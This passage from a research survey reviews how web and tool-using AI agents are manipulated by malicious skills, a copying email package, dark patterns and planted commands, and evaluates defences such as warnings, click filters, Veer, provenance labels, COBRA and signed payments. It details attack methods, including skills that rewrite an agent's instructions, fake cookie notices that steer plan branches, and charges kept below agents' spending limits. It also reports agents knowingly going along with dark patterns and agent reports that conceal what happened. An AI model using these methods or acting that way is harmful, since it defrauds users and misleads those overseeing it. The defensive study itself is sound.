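The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted them, but this did not remove it from computers that already had it. Postmark confirmed the impersonation and the hidden copying, and advised users to uninstall the package and consider changing any passwords they had sent by email. Neither Koi nor Postmark identifies a particular victim.

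### Harmful skills in public registries

Agents can also load skills, which are folders of instructions for a particular kind of task, often with code. As with tools, the publisher writes the description that makes a skill look useful. Researchers have found many harmful skills in public registries, but their counts differ widely.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) covers 98,380 skills, of which researchers confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. For *MalSkills* (2026), researchers ran a detection program on about 150,000 skills. It flagged 620, and a manual review confirmed 400 of these as harmful, or about one in 375 of all those scanned. The harmful skills came from all seven registries in the study. Three of the registries claimed to have security measures, yet they contained 262 harmful skills that nobody had previously reported.

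*SKILLLITE* (2026) reports a much higher figure from Cisco, which found that one campaign had planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, a popular registry. These made up roughly 20% of the registry, which implies that it held about 4,000 skills at the time. A single attacker who uploads skills in bulk can fill a large part of a small registry while barely affecting the overall figure across all registries.

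Copies inflate the numbers further. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, all confirmed by hand. Different versions of a skill count once, but a skill republished under another name or author counts again. There was no time to review everything the detectors had flagged, so the true total was higher. *MalSkillBench* (2026) covers 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concludes that they reflect a few large campaigns, most of them using familiar methods of spreading malware.

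*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes the closest match to a misleading menu option. Of 131 confirmed malicious skills, 82 combined a harmless cover story with a hidden effect. One offered to analyse shares but sent every request through a computer the attacker controlled. The other studies also include skills that work by giving the agent commands. For example, one in *MalSkillBench* rewrote the agent's instructions to redefine what the agent was.

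All these figures count what publishers uploaded. They do not show how many people installed the skills, how often an agent chose one, or what anyone lost.

### Chosen options and obeyed commands

The table sorts the main cases by what steered the agent. Several used both a misleading option and a planted command.

| Case | Misleading option | Planted command |
|---|---|---|
| Guardio's shop and bank email | A fake shop and a fake login page | None |
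| Guardio's captcha | A button falsely presented as meant for agents | Borderline |
| Brave's Reddit comment and Zenity's email | None | Collect private data and pass it on |
| Washington's attack on Atlas | None | Copy another site's content into a form |
| Manifold's forged click | None | None |
| Zscaler's licence-key site | A needless purchase presented as necessary | Hidden instructions to buy |
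| Zscaler's false DeBank | A copy of a real site | Rank the copy first |
| Unit 42's running shoes | A doubtful discount | Buy immediately |
| Microsoft's summary buttons | A button that does more than its label promises, pressed by a person | Remember the company |
| The postmark-mcp package | An email tool that keeps copies | None |

Only Guardio's shop, its bank email and postmark-mcp depend on a misleading option alone, and all three use old fraud methods that also work on people. The licence-key site almost fits this group, since its hidden text mainly supports a false claim about why the purchase is necessary.

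None of these reports documents a real attacker who steered an agent away from an honest option on the same menu and profited from it. In the laboratory experiments, agents were easy to steer in that situation. Such attacks may still be rare, or investigators may be searching in ways that miss them.

Planted commands are much easier to find than manipulated menus. Google and Microsoft both searched for words typical of planted commands, which a pre-ticked box for paid shipping or an invented customer review does not contain. A florist's page with a pre-ticked box looks the same whether the florist meant it for people or for agents. If an agent buys the shipping, nobody records it as an attack on an agent.

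Victims, like the user who pays $39 for the bouquet, may not notice either. Zscaler's director of security research, Amit Banker, told SC Media that attackers may ask for only $1 to $5 so that payments stay below agents' spending limits and do not trigger fraud alerts. Most people would not report a loss that small. The agent's own report of what it did may not reveal the problem, as with the captured clicks in Xu's desktop tests.

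Commercial interests, by contrast, give companies a reason to publish alarming reports. Guardio makes a browser extension that detects scams, as Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* points out. Koi, Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft also sell protection and recommend their own products in their reports. Brave was developing a competitor to the browser it criticised. These interests do not make the findings false, and some of these firms published facts that weaken their case, such as the 22 models that did not pay and the larger payments to the attacker's address.

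Claims about what a page or program contains are the most reliable part of these reports, because others can check them. Postmark, which had no stake in Koi's sales, confirmed what the copied package did. Claims about the amount of harm are much weaker. Those about postmark-mcp rely on an assumed number of active users, and those about the payment site rely on an incident database that goes beyond its source.

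## Trials of warnings, filters, state checks and human supervision

A trial of a defence has to measure how much the agent still gets done as well as how many tricks it avoids, because an agent that never places an order will never buy premium shipping by mistake. Yang and colleagues use three numbers for this. For each run *i* out of *N*, *D*ᵢ is 1 if at least one dark pattern worked and 0 otherwise, and *T*ᵢ is 1 if the agent finished the task and 0 otherwise.

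Dark-pattern success rate = (1/*N*) · Σ *D*ᵢ

Task success rate = (1/*N*) · Σ *T*ᵢ

Safe task completion = (1/*N*) · Σ *T*ᵢ(1 − *D*ᵢ)

The safe completion rate depends on how often an agent finishes the task and falls for the dark pattern in the same run, so it cannot be calculated from the separate rates of each alone. Without a defence, GPT-5.6-Luna finished 71 of the 88 single-pattern TrickyArena tasks and fell for the dark pattern in 26 runs. It did both in 18 runs, which leaves 53 safe completions, or 60.2%.

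VIGIL, which other researchers built to defend against instructions planted in tools' output, reviews each action the agent proposes and sends the agent back to replan if the action does not pass. On the 315 WebDecept cases, it cut the dark-pattern success rate from 37.5% to 9.5%, but that rate can be misleading on its own because the agent also completed far fewer tasks. Task completion fell from 47.6% to 10.2%, and safe task completion fell from 28.6% to 5.4%. In 268 of the 315 runs, the agent avoided the dark pattern but did not finish the task.

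Safe task completion can also be a misleading measure. SafePred, another earlier defence, predicts the consequences and risk of an action and requests a new plan if they violate its policy. It raised safe task completion on WebDecept to 38.7%, but dark patterns also succeeded slightly more often than before, in 38.1% of runs. Both rates rose because the agent finished more tasks, both with and without the dark pattern succeeding.

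Scores from the same benchmark may also include different runs. Shi and colleagues, who built WebDecept, leave out runs that end before the deception appears. Yang and colleagues include them, so an agent that gets lost on the way to the checkout looks safe in their scores.

### Warnings in the prompt

A warning is the easiest defence to add, since it needs only a few more lines in the agent's instructions. Cuvin and colleagues gave four agents definitions and examples of dark patterns and told them to avoid the elements involved. In their main text, they report that this reduced dark-pattern success by 12% on average, but they don't specify whether the figure is relative or in percentage points. For GPT-4o, the rate fell from 78.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 18.9 percentage points, or 24% in relative terms.

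Average task success rose much more, from 23.4% to 42.6%, but some of the additional successes were unsafe. Even if the 12% means percentage points, dark patterns still worked in about 63% of runs. The two rates add up to more than 100%, so in at least 5% of runs the agent must have both finished the task and fallen for the trick.

The warning helped most against false claims of urgency and popularity, which are easy to spot. It helped less against misdirection, perhaps because misleading wording looks like any other text on the page. Some agents recognised a dark pattern but went along with it because they thought it necessary or helpful. Another agent pressed a button labelled "TLDR: ACCEPT" after remarking that nobody reads terms and conditions.

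Ersoy and colleagues tested three versions of a warning to see whether more specific ones work better. The first only urged caution, the second gave examples of dark patterns the site might contain, and the third named the dark pattern and explained how to avoid it. They ran six agents three times with each version in two TrickyArena scenarios. In one, the agent had to buy the cheapest film from a shop that showed a subscription pop-up and added an unrequested warranty to the cart. In the other, it had to summarise a news article on a page with a prominent advertisement.

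The third version worked best, but agents still fell for the dark patterns 43.0% of the time. The paper reports this as a 31.8% reduction, again without specifying whether that is relative or in percentage points. The rate without a warning would have been about 63% in the first case and about 75% in the second. This is a best case, because users rarely know in advance which trick a site will use.

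Shi and colleagues tested a set of rules that a user could apply to any shop. The agent had to treat advertisements, pop-ups and button labels as unreliable and avoid links that might leave the site. Before checkout, it had to confirm that the cart held only what the user had requested and that the total matched the prices plus shipping and tax, minus discounts. If something was wrong, it had to stop. The table compares these rules with the one-sentence warning that the same agents otherwise received, so it does not show how the agents would behave without a warning.

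| Model | Unsafe action, altered cart | Task completed, altered cart | Unsafe action, inflated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 100% → 11% | 53% → 9% | 100% → 100% |
| GPT-4o | 100% → 14% | 42% → 46% | 100% → 88% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 100% → 27% | 49% → 29% | 100% → 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% → 19% | 24% → 22% | 100% → 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 100% → 26% | 17% → 10% | 100% → 83% |

The rules worked well against items slipped into the cart. GPT-5.1's rate of unsafe actions fell from 100% to 11%. Its task completion rate also fell, from 53% to 9%, but the user lost no safe purchases, because every purchase completed with the one-sentence warning in this scenario had included the unwanted item. GPT-5.1 made very few safe purchases under the rules because it usually stopped when it could have removed the item. GPT-4o did much better. It completed 46% of the tasks, and at most 14% of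 its runs were unsafe, so at least about 32% must have ended in a safe purchase.

The rules hardly helped against the inflated total, although they specified exactly which sum the agent should do. GPT-5.1 accepted a 20% overcharge every time, whether it saw only a screenshot, a screenshot with numbered marks, or a screenshot with an accessibility tree. This suggests that a poor view of the page was not the problem. It caught the error more often when the total was 1.5 or 2 times the correct amount.

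Rules can also interfere with each other. Shi and colleagues observed GPT-4o stopping at pop-ups it could have closed. In other runs, it wrote that it could not continue but never issued the stop command, and its replies became unusable. The researchers doubt that anyone could write a complete set of rules, because deceptive pages often combine individually harmless elements.

### A second model that reviews the page or the click

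A developer can have a second model check pages for dark patterns rather than rely on the agent to notice them. Cuvin and colleagues gave this filter model the screenshot and text of each page and asked it to identify any dark pattern and the element involved. They added its answer to the agent's input, along with an instruction to avoid that element.

The filter reduced dark-pattern success by an average of 28.6%, more than twice the effect of the warning, though it is again unclear from the paper whether this is a relative reduction. Average task success rose to 58.3%. The warning worked better than the filter against misdirection. The filter also helped relatively little with tricks that take several steps to undo, where an agent that knows which box is the problem still has to clear it, save the change and navigate back. Some agents also became confused about whether to follow the filter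 or the page.

The filter in that trial was an ordinary model with a prompt, but in *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to filter clicks. Before each click, their system, DUDE, receives a screenshot, the user's task and the click's coordinates. It predicts whether the click would land on a legitimate element, a deceptive one or nothing useful, and outputs a confidence score, *γ*, between 0 and 1. The click goes ahead only if DUDE classifies it as legitimate; otherwise the agent has to try something else.

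Training has two stages. In the first, the evaluator earns a reward *R* for each judgement:

*R* = *γ* if the judgement is right

*R* = −*α* · *ω* · *γ* if the judgement is wrong

The penalty weight *ω* is 1 for rejecting a good click and 10 for approving a deceptive one. The factor *α* adjusts the penalty for the position of the click and the size of the region the evaluator should have recognised. If *α* is 1 and the evaluator is 90% confident, a correct judgement scores 0.9, rejecting a good click scores −0.9, and approving a deceptive click scores −9. Without the unequal weights, the rate at which the evaluator approved deceptive clicks rose from 9.75% to 27.53%.

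The second stage changes the evaluator's prompt but not its parameters. Another model reads the cases the evaluator got wrong and condenses them into short written advice, which goes into the prompt. The software tests the new advice on a sample of old failures and successes, then repeats the process with the cases the evaluator still gets wrong.

Zhang and colleagues built a collection of 1,407 annotated screenshots, 497 of them deceptive, and tested DUDE on 200 tasks. These are the results with the larger of two evaluators.

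| Agent's model | Task success | Clicked on a deceptive element |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.5% → 63.5% | 2.0% → 0.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 43.5% → 58.0% | 23.5% → 1.5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 9.5% → 60.5% | 4.0% → 1.5% |

Two of the three agents rarely fell for deception even without the evaluator. They mostly failed by not clicking on anything useful, which happened in about 86.5% of GLM's runs, and the evaluator helped by having them try again. So only the UI-TARS results in the table really test resistance to deception. Its deception rate fell by 22 percentage points, a relative drop of 94%. With the smaller evaluator, UI-TARS avoided every deceptive element, but its task success fell from 43.5% to 35.5%.

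According to the paper's abstract, DUDE reduces susceptibility to deception by 53.8%. This must be a relative figure, because no agent in these tests fell for deception in more than a quarter of its tasks. It matches none of the reductions in the main comparison, which range from 38% to 100% depending on the agent and evaluator. It is also hard to reconcile the paper's limit of three steps per task with its reported averages above 25 for agents without DUDE. The paper describes the main results as using only the second stage, but one of them is identical to a result reported elsewhere for both stages together.

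In a separate test with Qwen3-VL-4B, the share of tasks with a deceptive click fell from 2.0% to zero with both stages, but rose to 5.5% with only the first and to 4.5% with only the second. The highest of these shares is just 11 of 200 tasks, so chance could explain much of the pattern.

### Repairing the page before the agent acts

DUDE checks whether a click lands on a deceptive element. A "Place order" button does not count as one, even when the shop has already ticked the box for premium shipping. Veer, a defence that Yang and colleagues published in September 2026, checks what the click would do and, if the user did not ask for that result, changes the page before the click.

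Suppose an agent is about to order the bouquet with the shipping box still ticked. Veer first determines what the user authorised in the original request, and must quote words from that request for each permission. Text on the shop's page can help identify which bouquet the user meant, but it cannot add permissions.

Veer then uses the current page and its records of earlier pages to predict what the click would commit the user to, including anything a preset choice would add to the order. If the predicted result is authorised, Veer allows the click. If Veer cannot determine this, it looks for more evidence within fixed limits and releases the click only if the doubt is resolved.

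Premium shipping is unauthorised, so Veer sets a goal with three parts, (*R*, *S*\*, *P*). *R* is the state that causes the problem, here the ticked box. *S*\* is the state to reach, an order without premium shipping. *P* is what must stay as it is, such as the flowers in the cart and the address. Veer plans all the steps before acting on the page, because experimenting on a live site would change the state it is trying to repair. For each step, the plan records the expected result and any earlier steps it depends on.

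Finally, Veer carries out the plan. It finds each control again on the live page, operates it and checks the result. If the box is still ticked, Veer abandons the remaining steps and makes a new plan for the same goal. Once all three parts of the goal are met, the agent resumes its task.

In one test, a user asked for the date of their last flu shot, and the agent was about to consent to broad sharing of health data. Veer declined consent, and the agent then found the date. In another, the agent was about to accept cookies while looking up a laptop. Veer opened the cookie options, detected that the problem remained, and made a second plan that declined the cookies.

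Yang and colleagues compared Veer with six other defences on an agent running GPT-5.6-Luna. Each cell gives the percentages for TrickyArena with one pattern, TrickyArena with several patterns and WebDecept, in that order. The warning and the filter come from Cuvin and colleagues. The table leaves out Spotlighting, which marks page content as untrusted and changed dark-pattern success by less than five points in every setting.

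| Defence | Dark pattern worked | Task completed | Task completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 / 54.4 / 37.5 | 80.7 / 66.2 / 47.6 | 60.2 / 38.2 / 28.6 |
| Warning | 17.0 / 50.0 / 26.7 | 80.7 / 67.6 / 43.8 | 69.3 / 39.7 / 31.7 |
| Second-model filter | 27.3 / 47.1 / 12.4 | 80.7 / 70.6 / 35.2 | 62.5 / 42.6 / 29.5 |
| DUDE, second stage only | 34.1 / 64.7 / 35.9 | 86.4 / 70.6 / 55.6 | 56.8 / 27.9 / 31.4 |
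| VIGIL | 15.9 / 39.7 / 9.5 | 71.6 / 58.8 / 10.2 | 59.1 / 38.2 / 5.4 |
| SafePred | 28.4 / 55.9 / 38.1 | 86.4 / 79.4 / 58.1 | 63.6 / 36.8 / 38.7 |
| Veer | 4.5 / 14.7 / 0.3 | 86.4 / 72.1 / 41.0 | 85.2 / 67.6 / 41.0 |

With one dark pattern, Veer raised safe task completion by 25.0 points compared with no defence and lowered dark-pattern success by 25.0 points. With several dark patterns, the changes were 29.4 and 39.7 points, and on WebDecept they were 12.4 and 37.2 points. Veer was also tested with a second agent program and a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It improved safe task completion in all 12 combinations of agent, model and benchmark setting, by 4.8 to 29.4 points.

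Yang and colleagues tested only DUDE's second stage, which others can reproduce from public material, and left out the first stage's trained evaluator. DUDE's poor results in this table are consistent with its own paper, in which the second stage alone also increased deception. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the full system, but it does illustrate the limits of judging clicks individually. When an item was slipped into the WebDecept cart, the agent failed in 37 of 45 cases both with and without this version of DUDE.

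Whether the warning or the filter worked better depended on the test. The filter was more effective in DECEPTICON, but the warning did better on single TrickyArena patterns. On WebDecept, the filter reduced failures with the inflated total from 39 of 45 cases to one, while the warning reduced them only to 35. A second model that only inspects the page may be more likely to detect a wrong sum than an agent that is also trying to complete a purchase. Warnings may also make an agent more susceptible. In one TrickyArena test about data sharing, the unprotected agent avoided the dark pattern in all three cases, while the agent with the warning fell for it in all three, though with so few cases this could be chance.

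### Stopping the agent and correcting the page

Yang and colleagues removed parts of Veer one at a time and repeated the single-pattern TrickyArena tests to see which parts mattered. Replacing repairs with a simple block on the harmful action had the largest effect. It reduced safe task completion from 85.2% to 50.0%, which is lower than with no defence. An agent that is blocked from pressing "Place order" and gets no help with the shipping box often doesn't finish the task.

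Allowing only one corrective click at a time before handing control back lowered safe task completion to 61.4%. Planning each step only after seeing the result of the last one lowered it to 80.7%, and removing the record of earlier pages lowered it to 77.3%. Most repairs were simple, though, as 17 of the 24 plans that Veer adopted had one step and the other seven had four.

Some pages cannot be repaired. In 90 WebDecept cases, a link is redirected or a total is inflated, and the benchmark specifies no safe way to finish. Veer was deceived in one of these cases and completed none of the tasks, while the unprotected agent completed 37. Veer's overall task success on WebDecept is therefore lower, at 41.0% compared with 47.6%. In the other 225 cases, Veer raised task success from 50.2% to 57.3% with no deceptive outcomes. SafePred completed 64.4% of those 225 tasks, but dark patterns worked in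 19.6% of its runs.

Veer can correct only what it can observe and reach through the browser. It cannot detect a charge that exists only on the shop's server. When a request is vague, it also cannot reliably determine what the user authorised. Veer and every other defence failed in all three cases involving one confusing choice on TrickyArena's news site.

Veer's approach seems better suited to preset choices, unwanted consent and items slipped into a cart than to fake reviews or fictitious prices. If an invented discount persuades an agent to buy the wrong air fryer, the purchase is still within the user's request, and no box on the page needs clearing.

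The tests are also fairly small, with one counted run per case, and the team that built Veer adapted the rival defences itself. Veer can take up to eight browser actions of its own per task, beyond the agent's usual allowance, and it needs several extra model calls. Yang and colleagues do not report how much time or money this takes, though either could decide whether anyone would use Veer for a purchase as small as a $27 bouquet.

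### People watching the agent

Many products leave the final check to the user. In the second phase of their study, Tang and colleagues asked 22 people to do eight of the first phase's 16 tasks themselves and to supervise OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. The researchers varied which eight tasks people did themselves and did not tell them that the study was about dark patterns.

The supervision was simulated. Participants watched a recording of Operator at work, with the agent's plan in one panel and its actions in another. They could pause the video, approve by letting it play, or skip the task if they disagreed. They could not take over and untick a box themselves.

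The table shows how often participants avoided six of the dark patterns.

| Dark pattern | Alone | Supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Item slipped into the cart | 70.0% | 100.0% |
| Harmful preset choice | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced disclosure of data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Unnecessary registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

The paper's text reports that supervision reduced susceptibility in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows that susceptibility fell in ten, stayed the same in four and rose in two. With 22 participants divided between the two conditions, one person's decision changes a rate by about nine percentage points, so only the larger differences deserve much weight.

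It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from supervision. In the first phase, Operator working alone avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and paused to ask the user about the other five. Those five, shown in the last five rows of the table, had the lowest avoidance rates of all the supervised tasks. In the other 11, at least 90% of participants avoided the trick, perhaps largely because Operator had already done so. Supervision was much less reliable when the outcome depended on a person's answer. Three quarters of participants let the unnecessary registration go ahead, and some of those who worked alone explained that websites normally require an account.

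Participants often avoided a dark pattern by abandoning the task. For example, some rejected Operator's work because it had not scrolled through the terms and conditions, though they had not noticed anything deceptive in them. The study counts this as avoidance, just as a benchmark counts an agent as safe when it gets stuck before the checkout. The study does not report how many supervised tasks were completed safely.

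Supervising Operator also narrowed people's attention. They reported missing a dark pattern 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product Operator had selected and missed manipulative claims about the others. Two inspected only the browser tab Operator had opened. One approved a purchase of rubbish bags, then later returned to the page and decided the bags were probably too small.

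The screen also made supervision harder. Eight participants described switching between the two panels and often missing actions because the display changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made a choice, and one assumed that it had picked the cheapest product. People who are busy working out what the agent is doing have less attention left for the shop's behaviour.

Most participants were happy to let an agent fill in forms or search through settings, but wanted to make decisions about money themselves. One suggested that the agent present its top three choices and let the user pick. Tang and colleagues recommend that a request for approval show what the agent checked, which options it considered and which suspicious elements it found. For the bouquet, the agent would point out the $12 shipping charge instead of only asking whether to place the order. Tang and colleagues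 did not test whether people would then notice more.

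## Marking where options come from and limiting what they can do

A language model receives a florist's own text, customer reviews and an advertiser's banner as one stream of words. Provenance marking adds labels showing who produced content or options, so that an agent or its software can treat sources differently. Developers can put these labels in the text the model reads or keep them in separate software that tracks each piece of data. They can also use digital signatures to link a tool or a purchase to a known party.

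A provenance label shows who wrote the content but not whether the author is honest. If a reviewer plants a command on the florist's page, a label marking the review as outside text gives the agent a reason to disregard the command. But the ticked box for premium shipping comes from the florist, whom the user wants to buy from, so a correct label would give the agent no reason to distrust the box. Provenance marking should therefore help more against outsiders' content and forged tools than against a site owner's own dark patterns.

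### Marks in the text the model reads

Spotlighting changes outside text before the model reads it. The model's instructions explain the change and tell the model not to obey anything in that text. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. Delimiting places a marker before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with a special character, so that the mark runs through the whole text. Encoding converts the text into a code such as Base64, which capable models can read.

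The Microsoft researchers tested these versions on 1,000 documents, each containing a command to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. Without them, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the command in about 50% to 60% of cases when asked to summarise the document. Delimiting roughly halved this rate, datamarking cut it to about 3%, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary language tasks, though GPT-4 handled encoded text well. All the planted commands were variations of one simple attack, so the low figures are probably a best case.

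Later tests at Google suggest that the marks make a model less likely to act on an injection mainly by breaking up the wording that triggers it, rather than by telling the model where text came from. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the version tested, which inserts marks every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. An invented customer review contains no trigger wording to break up. *PARSE* (2026) notes that Spotlighting gives no signal when hostile text imitates ordinary document content.

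Suppose the agent buying the bouquet uses datamarking. It reads the bouquet's name, the $27 price, the reviews and the words "premium shipping" with the same character between the words. This should make it less likely to obey a command in a review. But the mark does not distinguish the premium shipping option from the bouquet, and the agent cannot ignore all marked text because it needs that text to choose a bouquet.

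Yang and colleagues compared Spotlighting with Veer, their defence that corrects the page before the agent acts. The table shows the results without a defence and with Spotlighting.

| Test | Runs | Dark pattern worked | Task completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrickyArena, one pattern | 88 | 29.5% → 26.1% | 60.2% → 62.5% |
| TrickyArena, several patterns | 68 | 54.4% → 58.8% | 38.2% → 26.5% |
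| WebDecept | 315 | 37.5% → 35.6% | 28.6% → 27.3% |

Dark patterns worked in three fewer runs in the first test, three more in the second and six fewer in the third. Chance could easily explain these differences. Safe completion with several patterns fell by more, from 26 runs to 18.

These results fit the main argument, since most of the deceptive designs in both benchmarks are part of the site itself. Few of the designs contain planted commands, which Hines and colleagues designed Spotlighting to defend against, so the results don't show that it fails at that purpose. The comparison also covers only a uniform mark on everything from the page. A mark that distinguished the florist's text from an advertiser's might work better against the advertiser.

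### Labels that software tracks outside the model

A model can overlook or misread a label in its text, so some systems keep the labels in ordinary software that the model cannot override. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, and FIDES, from Microsoft, both build on an idea that Simon Willison described in 2023, in which one model plans the task from the user's request and never reads untrusted material. A second, quarantined model reads that material but cannot decide what to do next. In CaMeL, the planning model writes a complete program in advance. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the system labels inputs by their provenance and enforces its policies while the program runs. FIDES plans one step at a time and hides untrusted results from the planner by storing them in variables.

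Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out how the labels work. Each piece of data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). If the agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, the software gives *z* the label

ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*)

where ℓ stands for a label and ⊔ selects the stricter of two labels. Since T ⊔ U = U, anything that depends even partly on untrusted data is untrusted. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with a policy. A typical policy allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if trusted data alone led to the decision and to the important inputs. As *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes for FIDES, the tool runs only when this check succeeds.

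Other labels protect secrets by listing who may read each piece of data. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. A planted command therefore cannot make the agent send the user's address to a stranger, even if it fully deceives the model.

In the bouquet example, the user's request and address are trusted, and everything on the florist's page is untrusted. The agent found the bouquet's product number on that page, so the order depends on untrusted data. A strict policy requires asking the user before the order goes through, but it would require the same for a legitimate $27 order.

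Kolluri and colleagues let the user endorse a source instead of approving each action. If an email contains ten errands, endorsing the email once can replace ten approvals. If the user endorsed the florist's page, the agent could buy the bouquet without further questions, but the ticked box on that page would also be trusted.

### What the labels cost

In earlier tests, these systems lowered task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, the simulated office that the US AI Safety Institute also used. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair because it sets an agent that may never ask for help against an undefended one that, in a real product, would need a person's approval for many of its actions. The researchers therefore counted the approvals each agent would need on the tasks it completed. Basic labels reduced the number by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering task completion.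 Their own agent, Prudentia, which takes the policies into account when it plans, needed fewer still, by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. The researchers assumed that a person would approve every request, so the count does not measure whether people notice a bad one.

Web pages are harder to plan for than office tools with fixed functions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work from screenshots. The planner cannot see the screen, so its plan has to cover cookie notices, missing buttons and failed clicks in advance. The average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo. The paper's headline result, that the system keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance, allows five attempts per task. With one attempt, the version that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to operate the screen completed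 28% of the same 109 tasks.

This design stops a page from adding steps to the plan, but the page can still influence which planned steps the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, a plan might include closing any cookie notice that appears. They put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the agent followed it to another website. Checking the screenshot against the page's code caught the trick in one type of advertisement but not in another. A second model that checked the click could not reliably tell fake notices from real ones without also blocking legitimate tasks. Branch steering is a narrower form of menu manipulation, because the attacker can only choose among options that the planner has already allowed.

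### Limits on each branch of a plan

Developers can also restrict what each branch may do. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes COBRA, which sets limits on every branch before the agent sees any web content. The limits specify which sites, operations and values the branch may use, and software outside the model checks each outgoing request against them.

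On the team's own benchmark, branch steering succeeded in 94.4% of cases against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one that only separated planning from reading. It never succeeded against COBRA. When there was no attack, COBRA completed 97% as many tasks as the agent with separated planning. But the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks a limit in force at that moment, so it does not test whether a page can lead the agent to make a bad choice within the limits, such as buying the wrong one of two permitted bouquets.

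COBRA could stop the florist's shipping charge if the order request names the shipping method and the plan permits only standard delivery. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that COBRA cannot reliably enforce a spending limit when the order request omits the total. Many requests contain only product numbers, so COBRA would have to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement or a review could display a fake price.

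To control what the agent does within one site, COBRA also needs a description of the site's operations that the user has approved. In a separate test of 14 attacks that used an unauthorised operation on a permitted site, all succeeded without such descriptions and none succeeded with them. A program that explores websites can draft the descriptions, but its drafts contained every necessary operation for only 18 of 25 tasks. Zingrillo and colleagues would prefer site owners to publish the descriptions, but doubt that owners who earn money from human visitors will do so.

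Task completion again fell considerably. On 361 desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% in COBRA, while Kimi K2.5 fell from 42.1% to 25.5%. But a small model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, improved from 23.5% to 36.8% because GPT-5 did its planning in COBRA.

### Signed tools and verified publishers

A tool publisher can change a description after a user has approved it, or copy the name of a tool the user already trusts. COBRA prevents both by storing a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved description and the identity of its server. If the description changes, its fingerprint changes too, and new approval is required. Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA on nine published attacks, five of them involving impersonation or altered definitions, and it blocked all nine. Another proposal, ETDI, authenticates tool definitions and ties them to the user's permissions.

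Registries can check a publisher's identity before a tool reaches users. The official MCP registry requires publishers to prove that they control the GitHub account or web domain in a server's name. A check like this would have made it harder for the creator of postmark-mcp to pass the package off as Postmark's own, but it would not have detected the line of code that copied users' emails. A fingerprint of the tool's description would not have detected it either, because the description could stay the same. A fingerprint of the whole package would have changed with the harmful version, but someone would still have had to read the new code to find that line.

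COBRA also misses attacks that leave the agent's tool call unchanged. Of 1,223 cases from a benchmark of poisoned tools, it blocked all 1,210 in which the attack changed which tool the agent called or what it sent. In the other 13, the harmful call was identical to the legitimate one, and the server did the damage out of sight. The agent completed only 79% of its tasks under these attacks, mostly because its plans were poor.

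Verifying a publisher's identity also doesn't stop it from exaggerating. In the tool-selection experiments, some tools attracted agents with unsupported praise in their descriptions. Those tools would have been just as attractive with a valid signature, and an agent might reasonably give more weight to praise from a verified company.

### Signed purchases

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, applies signatures to the purchase itself. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* calls the signed records "mandates". A checkout mandate authorises the purchase of specific items, and a payment mandate authorises payment for them. The merchant signs the final checkout, and both mandates include its fingerprint, so nobody can use them for a different order or alter the order afterwards.

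If the user is present, the agent takes the finished order to a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, and the user approves it there. The florist's order would list a bouquet for $27 and premium shipping for $12. The signature prevents the florist from raising the total to $49 later, and the screen gives the user a chance to object to the shipping. If the user approves the order without noticing the shipping charge, the signature on the $39 order is still valid.

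If the user is away, AP2 relies on conditions that the user signed in advance. A spending limit of $30 blocks the $39 order and so stops the site owner's own dark pattern. The label on the shop's offer doesn't block the order, so the same order passes with a limit of $40.

The company that supplies the payment details checks the conditions on the payment, such as the budget, while the merchant checks the conditions on the items. A florist would therefore be responsible for rejecting its own profitable order if the order included paid shipping that the customer had ruled out. If the florist accepted the order anyway, the signed records could later be used to show the violation.

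*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out that AP2 protects what an agent executes but not how it decides. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) added one factual-sounding sentence about stock or a product's lineage to a listing. In 73.3% of tests, this moved the agent from a cheaper product to a more expensive one, and the resulting order passed every check. The attack worked on all 17 Google models they tried. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time on one of two models from other companies, so vulnerability is not inevitable.

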